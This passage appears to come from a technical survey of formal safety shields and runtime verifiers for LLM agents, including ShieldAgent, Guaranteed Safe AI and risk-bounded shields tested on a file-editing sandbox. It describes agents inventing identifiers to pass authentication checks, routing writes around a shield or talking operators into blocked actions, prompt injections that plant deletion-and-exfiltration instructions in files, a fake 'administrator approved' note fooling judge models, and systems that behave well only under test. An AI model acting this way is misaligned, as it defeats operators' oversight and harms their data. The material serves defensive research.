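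An offline study can show whether a rule's warning would have come in time. In 52.4 per cent of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the last harmful call, and in another 17.7 per cent one fired at that call. Only trials of symbolic guardrails on live agents can show what an agent would do after a refusal, or how many tasks would fail.

Some harm cannot be detected from the type or order of calls. The general rules flagged only 23.6 per cent of the unsafe records in R-Judge, a third collection, where many of those records involve misinformation, leaked private data or bad advice.

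### Weighted rules from policy documents

Companies usually have their rules in a handbook. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses GPT-4o to extract policies from such documents and translate them into temporal logic. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) identifies this step as the field's bottleneck. GPT-4o then splits vague rules into more concrete ones and merges duplicates. ShieldAgent groups the resulting rules by action into "rule circuits", so it needs to check a proposed deletion only against the rules about deletion.

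ShieldAgent extracts the action from the agent's output and retrieves the circuit for that action. A language model plans how to establish each fact the rules mention, for instance by searching the history, asking a smaller model a yes-or-no question or calling a content-moderation service. Generated code then checks each rule against those facts. Even if the logic is correct, the check can give the wrong answer if one of the models got a fact wrong.

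The last stage weighs the rules against each other. Each rule r has a weight θᵣ, learned from examples of safe and unsafe actions. With the facts held fixed, ShieldAgent compares acting with not acting:

P(act) ∝ exp(sum of θᵣ over the rules that hold if the agent acts)

P(refrain) has the same form. ShieldAgent allows the action if P(act) − P(refrain) ≥ ε, where the user chooses the threshold ε.

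Suppose every rule in a circuit says that the action requires some condition. Refraining then satisfies every rule, while acting loses the weight of each rule it breaks. If the action breaks one rule with weight 0.2, the difference is about −0.10. If that rule has weight 2, the difference is about −0.76. A threshold of −0.15 would allow the action in the first case and block it in the second.

Chen and colleagues use weights because some extracted rules are inaccurate or unimportant, and strictly enforcing them all would cause many false alarms. As a result, ShieldAgent can allow a call that breaks one of its own rules, so it isn't sound even relative to its own specification. Its probabilities reflect the learned importance of rules and don't limit the chance of harm, unlike those in methods that use probabilistic rules with proven bounds.

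Chen and colleagues tested ShieldAgent on a benchmark they built of about 3,100 runs in six web environments. They attacked a web agent by poisoning its memory or by altering the pages it visited. Averaged over the two attacks, ShieldAgent classified about 91 per cent of runs correctly, compared with 83 per cent for GuardAgent, an earlier guardrail that also uses a language model. ShieldAgent wrongly flagged 4.8 per cent of safe runs and identified 90.1 per cent of the violated rules. It took a little over 30 seconds per run, about half as long as GuardAgent. Chen and colleagues also tested it on three existing benchmarks, to which they had to add policies and recorded runs. Its accuracy on these was between 87 and 94 per cent, again higher than that of the other methods.

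They also tried it on live runs, where it checked each action and gave the agent feedback. The share of completed tasks that complied with policy rose in every environment, for example from 23 to 51 per cent on GitLab and from 68 to 81 per cent on a map site. Between a fifth and a half of completed tasks still broke a policy, depending on the environment.

### What a monitor can enforce

Some requirements can't be enforced by any monitor, however good its rules. In 2000, Schneider showed that a monitor that can only watch a run and halt it enforces only safety properties. A requirement is a safety property if every run that violates it does so at a definite point, after finitely many steps, and nothing later in the run can repair the violation. "Never write to a production file without confirmation" is a safety property because the first unconfirmed write violates it, whatever the agent does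 afterward.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives as a counterexample the rule that an agent must eventually confirm every payment. As with the drone that must eventually deliver its parcel, no finite delay breaks the rule. A monitor that halts the run at some point after a payment would also halt an acceptable run that was about to confirm. If the monitor never halts the run, it allows runs that pay and never confirm.

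Monitors that can edit the run, called edit automata, do better. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker described them in 2005. An edit automaton can hold back the payment until the agent confirms it and then release both, so the outside world gets either the complete pair or nothing. This works if the delay does no harm, but it is awkward for a tool-using agent, which normally waits for one call's result before making the next.

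Ray studies a gate that must decide before an irreversible call takes effect. It can allow the call, block it or substitute another, but it can't hold the call for later. Ray requires the gate to prevent every violation and never to alter a compliant run. He proves that a gate can do both for exactly those safety properties whose acceptable histories it can recognise with its memory. The gate can't enforce the payment rule this way because it can't take back a payment it has allowed, and blocking one would alter a run that was going to confirm it. Substitution doesn't let the gate enforce any more properties, although a harmless replacement may preserve more useful work than a block.

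The condition on memory affects practical rules such as a daily spending cap for each recipient, which needs a separate counter for each recipient and day. If a rule language allows two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero, no algorithm can determine for every policy whether it would ever block anything. The problem is solvable in a restricted language whose counters only go up and whose rules compare each counter only with fixed limits. That language can still express spending caps and "send nothing after the user revokes access".

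*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) points out that a safeguard can block only events that the system controls and can base its decisions only on what it observes. For example, a rule that the agent must confirm each payment within an hour is a safety property, because it is violated at the moment the hour runs out. But a safeguard that only blocks tool calls can't enforce this rule, since it can't stop time from passing or make the agent confirm.

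Ray's theorem also assumes that the gate has correct answers to the questions in its rules. Checking whether a recipient is on an approved list is easy, but checking whether an email contains personal data usually requires another model, which can make mistakes or be manipulated. Ray tested eleven such models by adding a short note to the text they were judging, which claimed that an administrator had already given approval. With a fixed decision threshold, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the models.

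### Actions that carry their own proof

The agent's operator normally runs the verifier. If the agent acts on someone else's system, say by sending a payment order to a bank, the bank has to trust that the check took place. Proof-carrying code, which Necula introduced in 1997, solves a similar problem for programs. The producer supplies a proof that the program obeys the recipient's safety policy. The recipient checks the proof before running the program, so it doesn't have to trust the producer. This check is mechanical, even if the proof was hard to find.

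*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes the same for an agent's actions. The certificate would show that an action satisfies an agreed policy written as a logical formula, whereas a digital signature shows who sent the action.

The method translates the formula into an arithmetic expression that is zero if the formula holds and positive if it does not. An equation t = t′ becomes (t − t′)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. A sum is zero only if all its parts are, because no part can be negative, and a product is zero only if at least one factor is.

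The production rule makes a small example. Suppose the files have numbers and the log contains confirmations for files 4 and 7. A write to file w is then allowed if w = 4 or w = 7, which becomes

(w − 4)² × (w − 7)²

The result is 0 for w = 7, so that write complies, but 16 × 1 = 16 for w = 8, so that write does not. Existing cryptographic methods can produce a short proof that such an expression equals zero. The recipient can check this proof without repeating the calculation and, if necessary, without seeing the private data.

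Gabbay provides the mathematics and leaves open how to write the specifications, audit them and deploy the system. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) mentions another design in which a proof accompanies an action from one system to the next.

Gabbay stresses that a certificate does not prove that the specification is the right one. The certificate's validity also depends on the security of the cryptography and on the data that went into it. In the example, a valid certificate shows that the log used for the proof contained a confirmation for file 7. That entry could still be forged, or the person who confirmed the change could have been wrong to do so.

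## What the guarantee takes for granted

A forged log entry is one way a valid certificate can admit a harmful action. Another is what Dantas and colleagues call false assurance, where a model checker finds no violation because it checked the wrong formula. For the file-editing agent, the specification could be wrong, the facts could be poorly chosen or false, or the agent could reach the files by a route that bypasses the shield.

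### Rules that miss the intention

The file-editing agent must not call send after deleting something. Suppose the specification counts only delete calls as destructive, and the agent overwrites a file with empty content. The data is also lost, but the shield permits the send that follows. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that enforcement at run time cannot supply a condition that the policy's author left out.

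A language model that translates plain-language instructions into formal rules can introduce errors. Dantas and colleagues cite *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark on which only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of translations were semantically correct, meaning that they described the intended task. Each model read a description of a planning task and wrote it in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. To check the translation, a program turned it and a reference version into graphs of objects and facts, added whatever the goals left implicit, and looked for a renaming of the objects that made the two graphs identical.

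With no examples or extra training, GPT-4o wrote PDDL that a program could parse in 96.1 per cent of cases and that had a solution in 94.4 per cent, but only 24.8 per cent of its output was correct. Gemma 2 27B had the best result in the study, 34.2 per cent correct, after training on the benchmark's own data.

The tasks behind both figures involve stacking blocks, moving balls between rooms and painting tiles. They describe starting positions and goals, not prohibitions, so neither figure measures how often safety rules contain errors. Many of the errors also came from models adding object types that the planning domain does not use. A simple checker can catch those mistakes, but it can't catch a plausible rule with the wrong meaning.

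Newer models do far better on the same material. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested each model on about 60 Planetarium problems, with up to two rounds of automatic repair. GPT-5.5 produced a correct translation in 93 per cent of cases, or 98 per cent when the prompt included a worked example. Opus 4.7 got all 60 right in both conditions. The much smaller GPT-4.1 mini got 27 per cent right without the example and 42 per cent with it.

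So the 2024 range no longer describes the best models. But a perfect score on 60 problems is still compatible with a true error rate of nearly 5 per cent, and the newer models may have seen the benchmark in training, because it has been public since 2024. Its descriptions are also close in structure to the PDDL that the models have to produce from them, and few company manuals are written that way.

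On problems with durations and quantities, 93 to 100 per cent of the two strong models' translations passed every check that did not use the reference, but only 7 to 25 per cent matched the reference. A match required the same encoding apart from the names of objects, so some of the mismatches are probably valid alternatives. For translation into temporal logic, Dantas and colleagues found no study with a semantic error rate below 10 per cent in open-ended domains.

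Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested models on looser language. Employees of their company, most of whom had never used PDDL, wrote 90 goals, and six models from 2025 handled 92 to 96 per cent of them correctly. Half of the goals could not be expressed in the vocabulary supplied, and the correct response was to say so. Each model still wrote formal versions of two to four of those 45 goals.

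That error is easy to overlook in a safety rule. An operator might ask the file-editing agent never to touch files that customers rely on, when the only relevant term in the vocabulary is "protected directory". A translation that forbids changes to the protected directory looks reasonable, but it doesn't protect any of those files that are stored elsewhere.

### Checking a translation

A second language model can check the formal translation against the original text. Rosa and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini for this and inspected 24 of its verdicts by hand. Thirteen were correct, which is hardly better than chance. Of the 12 translations it accepted, 3 were unfaithful, and of the 12 it rejected, 8 were faithful. A stronger model would presumably do better, but the sample doesn't show by how much.

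Running the policy on recorded actions may not reveal much either. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used language models to translate an 88-rule policy for a medical-records agent into Cedar, a language for access rules. One program checked the drafts for syntax errors and contradictions, and a language model judged whether they matched the text. Mondl and colleagues, who work for the company Sondera, then applied the policies to existing recordings. Another group had already written guardrails by hand for 23 of the 88 rules. Even with those guardrails in place, the Cedar policies blocked 167 of 300 ordinary runs.

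Mondl and colleagues attribute the extra blocking to broader coverage of the policy. But agents tried to change a record in 86 of those runs, and the policies blocked 85. A one-line rule against all changes would have blocked all 86. The two translated rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and obtain confirmation before writing. Those blocks may well be correct, but the experiment measured coverage, not whether an agent that followed the policy could still do its job.

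*FOL-Proof* (2026) uses a logical comparison instead of the second model's output. A grammar-based analysis derives possible readings of the original sentence, and a prover tests whether the candidate formula is equivalent to one of them. The system certifies the translation if it is, and abstains if the comparison is inconclusive. The certificate is sound only if every reading the analysis derives is admissible.

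An admissible reading of a rule may still be the wrong one. "A confirmation must precede every production write" can mean that one confirmation covers all later writes, or that each write needs its own. Only the person who wrote the rule knows which they meant, but equivalence to either reading would be enough for a certificate.

### Facts that the abstract state leaves out

Suppose an operator confirms a production write and withdraws the confirmation ten minutes later. The abstract state has a fact for "has confirmation" but none for a withdrawal, so it doesn't change and the shield still permits the write.

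When a designer knows that the abstract state is incomplete, the gap leads to wrong refusals, as in the earlier example of a confirmation given in chat. A gap the designer overlooks, as here, leads to missed violations, because a verifier can guard against an unsafe history only if its model contains that history. If the designer never thought of withdrawals, the model has none, and every history with a confirmation looks safe to the verifier.

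The rule language can also create such a gap. Cedar evaluates each request on its own, so it cannot enforce an order of actions unless some other component records the history and supplies it. Mondl and colleagues leave rules about order to future work.

Adding a fact to record withdrawals would double the number of states, so a shield that learns from logs would have fewer observations of each. Statistical tests on logged runs can reveal some missing facts, but only ones that affected what happened in those runs.

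### Facts that are wrong

The abstract state also records whether the agent is in the protected directory. If a program infers this from the text of the file path, the record can be wrong, because an ordinary-looking path can be a link to a production file. The shield then permits a forbidden write. Following the link before the check solves this, unless another process swaps the file for a link between the check and the write. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. To prevent it, the system has to check and write in one step that no other process can interrupt.

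Some facts come from the agent itself. A write call might include the number of the change request that authorises it, and language models sometimes invent such identifiers. In a study that Dantas and colleagues cite, agents got past authentication checks by making up user identifiers. A verifier that only checks whether the call contains a number would accept an invented one. If it only checks that the request exists, it could accept a request that concerns another file or is still waiting for approval. The verifier therefore has to fetch the request itself and check that it covers the file being written and has been approved.

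Mondl and colleagues generate the vocabulary of their policies from the tool definitions, so a policy cannot refer to a tool or field that does not exist. But this does not verify that the value in a particular call is true.

Where a learned model supplies the facts, some of them will be wrong. Suppose a classifier reads the operator's messages and reports a confirmation in 1 per cent of cases where nobody gave one. If the agent proposes 1,000 unconfirmed writes, about ten get through, although the rule permits none. Each time the agent retries after a refusal, the slightly different text in the transcript may give it a new chance of getting through.

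A learned fact can have the wrong meaning and still produce the right behaviour. Marra and colleagues describe a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Because the car stops in both cases, the system may learn to represent pedestrians as red lights. The mistake matters once developers reuse the component in an emergency vehicle, which is allowed to cross red lights but must still stop for pedestrians. Road tests of the first car's stopping behaviour would not have revealed the mistake.

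### Routes around the shield

Even when its rules are right and its facts are true, the verifier protects only against actions that pass through it. The guarantee therefore requires every action covered by the specification to go through the verifier, which security engineers call complete mediation.

Suppose the file-editing agent may write freely to a staging folder, and a scheduled job copies that folder to the protected production directory every night. The agent's writes then change production even though none of its calls touches that directory. The designers could prevent this by forbidding unconfirmed writes to the staging folder, but only if they know about the job.

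Complete mediation depends on how engineers set up the whole system. The process that runs the agent should have no passwords or network access of its own, so that the shielded tools are its only way to act. The agent must also be unable to edit the rules, the verifier or the records that supply the verifier's facts. If the verifier crashes, actions should stop. Mondl and colleagues block the agent's actions whenever the policy engine or the software around it fails.

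An agent can also get around the shield through conversation. Cedar can deny a tool call, but Mondl and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot stop an agent from giving bad advice. If the shield refuses a production write, the file-editing agent can tell the operator that the change is harmless and ask them to make it. A shield could check each message as an action too, but the verifier would then have to judge what the message might lead a person to do.

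### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want guarantees of this kind for AI systems with much wider effects, above all those that could cause catastrophic harm. Their proposal has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
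- A verifier produces a certificate, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

The shield for the file-editing agent is a tiny instance of the framework that Dalrymple and colleagues propose. Its world model is a table of transitions between 16 states, and its specification forbids two harmful sequences. In the full framework, the specification should encode how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation, and the world model should cover all future effects relevant to that specification. The guarantee can be a proof that no violation occurs, a sound upper limit on the probability of one, or, if neither is possible, an estimate of such a limit that converges as computation increases.

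Dalrymple and colleagues rest their case largely on the weakness of testing. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for several months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. A developer could also plant a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to find, and a system that detects testing could behave well only during tests. They compare the situation with civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade.

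Dalrymple launched a related research programme, Safeguarded AI, at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funding body. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme's second technical area was meant to support a general-purpose workflow for building such systems. A June 2025 call, listed in DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025), offered £18 million for a single team to lead the machine-learning work. ARIA then stopped the selection and cancelled the technical area, as it explained in an interview that November (ARIA, 2025).

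The programme continues with a different emphasis. In *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, ARIA plans an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents can use to produce formally verified artefacts. Its scope has widened from controlling physical systems to areas such as software and hardware verification, and the first showcase is cybersecurity. ARIA presents the change as a response to the rapid progress of frontier AI. Dalrymple has moved to an advisory role.

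The new focus may produce useful results sooner, because a programming language has exact rules and a proof about a program can use them directly. But it makes little progress on the hardest part of the 2024 proposal, which is building a trustworthy model of the world outside the computer.

### Modelling an open world

A guarantee that required a model of everything would be out of reach, because nobody has equations for how a reader will react to an email or what strangers will do with new software. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model needs only the detail that matters for the specification, and that where the details are uncertain, modelers can err on the side of caution by including more possible outcomes than will actually occur.

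This works well for a file system, but in open-ended tasks caution rules out useful actions. If the model assumes that any email might persuade someone to do something harmful, the shield must forbid all email. Someone also has to judge which effects are relevant before any proof can begin, and people tend to miss effects like those of a forgotten nightly copying job.

The specification raises a similar problem, since "harm" has no agreed formal definition. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that harm and causation are hard to formalise. They point to theoretical proposals and definitions for particular settings, and to the option of using several specifications at once or a probability distribution over them. Using several specifications helps if at least one covers the harm. If all of them count only delete calls as destructive, the agent can still overwrite the file.

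A deeper objection is that the proposal's argument against relying on tests also applies to its world model. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests of an AI system are unreliable because conditions change, not least through the use of AI. Someone also has to establish by observation that the world model is accurate, and the same changes can make it wrong.

The proposal still has an advantage here, because engineers can test a model of the file system without relying on the agent's good behaviour. Tests of the agent itself may mislead if it behaves differently under test, whereas a file system works the same way whatever the agent is trying to achieve. The advantage shrinks when the environment contains people. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves mention that drivers who get used to self-driving cars may become more aggressive around them.

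On balance, the replies are convincing for systems with known mechanics and few ways to act, but much weaker as support for a general promise that an AI system will not harm anyone.

### Proof, test and assumption

For the file-editing agent, the safety claim breaks down into smaller claims that need different kinds of support.

| Claim | Available support |
|---|---|
| In the 16-state model, no permitted sequence of calls causes harm | Proof, by checking every state and action |
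| A revised policy permits nothing that the old one refused | Proof, by a solver |
| The rules express what the operator wants | Tests on example cases and review by the operator |
| The facts in the abstract state are true | Proof that a lookup works correctly, given accurate records; measured error rates for a classifier |
| Every route to production passes through the verifier | Proof relative to a description of the system; attempts to find a way around |
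| HALT does no harm | Assumption, based on knowledge of the system |
| Future runs resemble the tested ones | Assumption, which monitoring may later contradict |

Test results are easy to overrate. If failures are independent, a self-driving car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37 per cent chance of covering a million miles without a failure. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore overstate the evidence when they conclude that a car that covers that distance without a test driver's intervention probably fails less than once per million miles in the same conditions. Similarly, attempts to get around a shield can find a way through, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

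Engineers can sometimes replace one assumption behind the guarantee with another. If the file-editing agent's shield reads confirmations from a database instead of using a classifier to interpret messages, engineers no longer need to measure the classifier's error rate, but the shield then depends on who can write to that database.

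## Bounding the probability of harm

A shield that permits only actions that can never contribute to harm must refuse a lot of useful work, because tool calls can go wrong and classifiers can misclassify messages. A shield can instead certify that the probability of harm during a whole task stays below a chosen limit ε. Per-step thresholds don't guarantee this, because they rate each action as if the agent will behave as safely as possible afterwards. Baheri and Wei, however, assume that the agent always chooses the most dangerous action the shield permits.

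### The most dangerous permitted agent

Their method begins with the abstract state, whose true-or-false facts they call Boolean predicates. A few predicates have only finitely many combinations of values, which turns the agent loop into a finite Markov chain with actions. The probability P(s′ | s, a) of the next state s′ then depends only on the current state s and the action a. This is a strong assumption, because it means that, given the predicates and the action, the rest of the transcript contains no further information about what happens next.

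Baheri and Wei also assume that harm is permanent, so the system never leaves an unsafe state. They assume that HALT always ends the task harmlessly, and that the environment responds to an action the same way whichever model proposed it.

Let Vₕ(s) be the highest probability of harm within h more calls that any agent behind the shield could cause from state s. It is 1 in unsafe states and 0 once the agent has halted. In all other states V₀ is 0, and for h of at least 1

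Vₕ(s) = max over a in D(s) of Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₕ₋₁(s′)

This recursion takes the maximum over the permitted actions, whereas the earlier one for probabilistic shields took the minimum over all actions. Suppose the shield permits a call that causes harm 1 per cent of the time and otherwise changes nothing. With the minimum, the risk is zero, because the agent could always halt. With the maximum, the agent makes the call every time, so the risk over ten calls is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent. A shield with a 5 per cent limit would have to forbid the call.

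An agent that randomises or uses the whole transcript can't exceed this maximum. If it randomises between permitted actions, its risk is an average of their risks, which can't be higher than the largest of them. Using the transcript doesn't raise the maximum either, because under the Markov assumption the transcript adds no information about the next state once the current state and action are known.

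The bound therefore still holds when an operator replaces the model, provided that the environment, the tools, their permissions, the predicates and the definition of harm stay the same. The new model chooses from the same permitted actions, so the maximum already covers it. *ProbGuard* (2025) instead learns a Markov chain of the agent's behaviour from recorded runs. This can give a tighter estimate for one agent, but a new model behaves differently and needs new recordings.

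### Learning the probabilities from logs

The true probabilities P(s′ | s, a) are unknown, so Baheri and Wei estimate them from logs of earlier runs. Each pair of a state and an action is a row of the model, and the estimates for that row are the fraction of times each next state followed.

An agent's earlier results influence which rows it visits and how often, so the number of logged observations for a row may depend on their outcomes. This would invalidate the usual confidence intervals. Baheri and Wei avoid this problem by fixing a number n for each row before they look at any data, then using only the first n observations from that row.

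Around each estimate they put a confidence set. It contains every probability distribution whose total absolute difference from the estimate is at most the radius

β = √( (2/n) × ln( (2ᵏ − 2) × R / δ ) )

Here k is the number of possible next states in the row, R is the number of rows, and δ is the accepted probability that at least one of the sets misses the true distribution. The formula comes from a standard inequality, which states that the probability of an estimate from n observations being off by β or more is at most (2ᵏ − 2)e^(−nβ²/2). Setting this bound to δ/R for each row keeps the total failure probability to at most δ, and solving for β gives the radius.

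With 3 outcomes, 200 rows and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is ln(6 × 200 / 0.05) = ln(24,000), or about 10.09. With 1,000 observations, the radius β is √(0.002 × 10.09), or about 0.14. With 10,000 it is about 0.045, so ten times as much data shrinks the radius only by a factor of about 3.

When one outcome gains probability, others must lose the same amount, so a radius of 0.142 lets at most 0.071 of probability move between outcomes. The robust version of the recursion moves it from the least dangerous outcomes to the most dangerous. Suppose that in the logs a call ended harmlessly 90 per cent of the time, caused harm 2 per cent of the time, and led to a state with a 10 per cent risk of harm the other 8 per cent of the time. The call's estimated risk is 2.8 per cent. Under the worst distribution in the confidence set, the risk is 9.9 per cent with 1,000 observations and 5.0 per cent with 10,000.

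Running the recursion with these worst cases gives the certificate, an upper bound on the risk over the whole task. In the certificate, ε limits the chance of harm in one task, and δ is the chance that the logs were so unrepresentative that this limit doesn't hold. Since δ covers all the rows at once, developers can use the same logs both to design the shield and to certify it.

### Actions the logs never show

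If a row has fewer than n observations, Baheri and Wei ignore those observations and allow every distribution over the possible outcomes. The worst of these distributions puts all the probability on the most dangerous outcome, so an action missing from the logs is treated as certain to have that outcome. The shield blocks the action wherever this would break the limit, but it permits an action that cannot lead to harm, even without data.

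The method works even if the logs contain no accidents, so operators don't have to delete production files to collect data. An engineer doesn't need to know how likely each outcome of an action is, but does have to list every possible outcome. Listing too many makes the bound looser, while leaving one out breaks the guarantee because the confidence set then excludes the true probabilities.

The algorithm finds a shield by first permitting everything, then forbidding one action in one state at a time until the certificate is within ε. It gives priority to actions whose removal greatly reduces the risk and that a reference policy for the task rarely uses. Without the second criterion, it would tend to block the agent's first moves, because that is the easiest way to prevent harm. It always produces a certified shield, if necessary one that permits only HALT, but not always the least restrictive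 one.

### Certified and true risk

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a 7 × 7 grid, where they knew the true probabilities and so could calculate the true risk. An agent crosses from one corner to the opposite corner in at most 16 moves. The nine cells in the centre are unsafe, and 16 per cent of moves slip. Without a shield, the worst possible agent reaches an unsafe cell almost every time.

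Given 12,000 logged episodes and a risk limit of 10 per cent, the algorithm produced a shield with a certified risk of 7.2 per cent and a true worst-case risk of 0.9 per cent. An adversary that always made the most dangerous permitted move reached an unsafe cell in 1.0 per cent of 40,000 episodes. The same shield's certified risk fell from 18.9 per cent when computed from 3,000 episodes to 2.3 per cent when computed from 120,000.

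They then drew 100 separate sets of logs at each of two sizes and built a new shield from each set. The true risk of every shield was within both the certificate and the limit.

| Logged episodes | Average certified risk | Average true worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 7.6% | 0.2% |
| 12,000 | 7.4% | 0.8% |

More data hardly changed the certified risk here, because the algorithm permitted more actions as certainty grew. The true risk rose for the same reason but stayed far below the limit, which means the shield was stricter than necessary. The 12,000-episode shield forbade 50.5 per cent of the state-action pairs, and would have forbidden 25.5 per cent if the method could have used every observation instead of discarding the surplus.

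### Five shields for the file-editing agent

The second environment is the file system with a protected production directory. A scripted agent that always worked correctly supplied 4,000 episodes of logs, which contained no example of either harmful sequence. Baheri and Wei built five shields from these logs with a limit of 5 per cent and tested each against an adversary. They repeated the experiment with 200 random seeds.

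| Shield | Treatment of the logs | State-action pairs forbidden | Harm by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count threshold | Forbids any pair seen fewer than 10 times | 80.2% | Never |
| Dirichlet | Uses Bayesian estimates with 95% credibility | 8.3% | Never |
| Baheri and Wei's | Takes the worst case in each confidence set | 4.2% | Never |
| Plug-in | Treats the estimates as exact | 0% | Always |
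| Policy-specific | Certifies only the agent that made the logs | 0% | Always |

The plug-in shield failed because the harmful sequences never appeared in the logs. It gave them a probability of zero, certified zero risk and permitted everything. Baheri and Wei's shield needed to forbid only about 4 of the 96 pairs.

The percentages are a poor measure of lost work, though. The scripted agent succeeded in 99 per cent of episodes behind all five shields and never proposed a forbidden call, even when the shield forbade four-fifths of calls. An agent that makes mistakes and has to recover would probably lose more work behind a stricter shield.

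The certified risk of their own shield was zero only because no permitted call has harm on its list of possible outcomes, so the result depends little on statistics. With 4,000 observations per row, the radius is roughly 0.06, and any permitted call that could cause harm directly would have added about 3 percentage points to the worst-case risk. The sandbox therefore tests how the method treats unseen actions, while the grid tests its estimates of probability.

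### Seven agents behind one shield

Baheri and Wei next tested language models with the shield they had built from the scripted agent's logs, without adjusting it. They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each at two temperatures, which control how random a model's output is. Including the scripted agent, they tested seven controllers, each for 150 episodes. In 39 of the 150 episodes, the first file contained a planted instruction to delete the production logs and email them out.

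Without the shield, between 0 and 84.7 per cent of a controller's episodes ended in harm. With it, none of the 1,050 episodes did. They report detailed results for five of the seven:

| Controller | Harm without shield | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, temperature 0 | 70.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, temperature 0 | 78.7% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
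| Qwen2.5 7B, temperature 0 | 20.7% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, temperature 1 | 21.3% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

At temperature 0, the 7B model caused harm only when attacked, but the attack worked in 31 of the 39 episodes. The shield stopped the attack by refusing one delete in each attacked episode. It refused nothing else, so the model's success rate didn't change.

The 3B model benefited from the shield. It tended to call chmod on the production directory before it had confirmation. When the shield refused and the software asked for another proposal, the model often obtained the confirmation it had skipped. Ending the episode at the first refusal would have been just as safe but prevented this recovery. The 1.5B model started with the same forbidden call and never recovered, so each of its episodes ended in HALT.

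With no harm in 150 episodes, each controller could still have a true harm rate of up to 2 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The corresponding limit for the average over all seven controllers is 0.29 per cent. The mathematical argument is a stronger reason to expect zero harm, if its assumptions hold. They hold by construction in this sandbox, because Baheri and Wei wrote both the environment and the predicates. The episodes mainly show that the software worked and that an agent can still finish the task with it in place.

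The language models are also small ones from 2024, and each chose from six tool names. A stronger model doesn't weaken the proof, but it makes a gap in the engineer's list of outcomes more dangerous, because a more capable agent is more likely to find it.

### A test that can only refute

Logs can provide more direct evidence against the Markov assumption than against the other assumptions. If it holds, the next state should not depend on the previous state once the current state and action are fixed. Baheri and Wei tested this for every row with enough data and found no dependence in any of the 160 rows on the grid or the 15 in the file system. When they deliberately removed the confirmation predicate, they found dependence in 4 of 7 rows, as expected.

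Finding no violation doesn't prove that the assumption holds. The test covers only rows that the logging agent visited, and it checks only one state back, so it could miss a withdrawal of permission five calls earlier. Checking further back quickly exhausts the data. In the grid, taking the previous action into account as well left no rows with enough observations to test.

They also calculate how much a mild violation would raise the certified risk. If histories with the same abstract state can shift an action's outcome probabilities by a total of up to η, the certified risk for a task of T calls rises by at most Tη/2. For 10 calls and a limit of 5 per cent, η would have to be 0.01 or less to keep this increase alone within the limit. The largest difference they measured in the file system was 0.08, which corresponds to an increase of up to 40 percentage points. Randomly shuffled data produced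 differences of up to about 0.20, so 0.08 is no evidence of a violation, but the test is far too noisy to show that η is below 0.01.

Engineers who add a predicate after a failed test need fresh logs for the certificate, because they have fitted the model to the old ones. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies statistical certificates for multi-step agents, warns that such certificates hold only under modelling assumptions and the assumption that results transfer to deployment. Audits don't test these assumptions, and changing them can substantially alter the certified figure.

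### Spending a risk budget

Baheri and Wei's shield grants the same permissions every time the agent enters a state, so those permissions must be strict enough for an agent that takes every permitted risk. A shield with a risk budget bases its permissions on how much risk the agent has already taken, so it can let a cautious agent take a later risk that it would block for a reckless one.

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the shield tracks y, the highest violation probability it can still allow. The agent proposes an action together with a new budget for each possible next state. Each budget must be at least the smallest violation probability achievable from its state. The shield accepts the proposal if the average of the new budgets is at most y, even under the worst transition probabilities consistent with the data.

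This avoids the impossibility result of Heck and colleagues. In their example, with two equally likely states and a limit of one half on the probability of disaster, the agent may assign a budget of 1 to either state and 0 to the other, because the average is one half. It can't assign 1 to both, because the average would exceed the limit. The shield therefore admits each safe policy without admitting their unsafe combination, and *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves that it admits exactly the safe policies of the model. Heck and colleagues' shields can't do this because they depend only on the agent's actions, whereas here the agent commits to a budget for each state before the state is drawn at random. A language model doesn't produce these budgets on its own, so other software would have to choose them.

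*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) uses a simpler budget for language-model workflows. Before each step, the system estimates the step's tail risk (the risk of rare but severe outcomes) and compares it with the remaining budget. If the step would exceed the budget, the system rejects it, returns to the state before the step, and samples a different action. A step that would use up the budget exactly may go ahead, but the workflow then ends. If the estimates are too low, the actual risk can exceed the budget.

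One can also set a budget for whole episodes without modelling the environment at all. Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *G-CARB*, score each proposed call for risk and stop the agent at the first score above a threshold. To choose the threshold, they replay logged episodes and count how many would have included harm before the stop. With n episodes and a budget α, they take the highest threshold at which

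(1 + number of harmful episodes) / (n + 1) ≤ α

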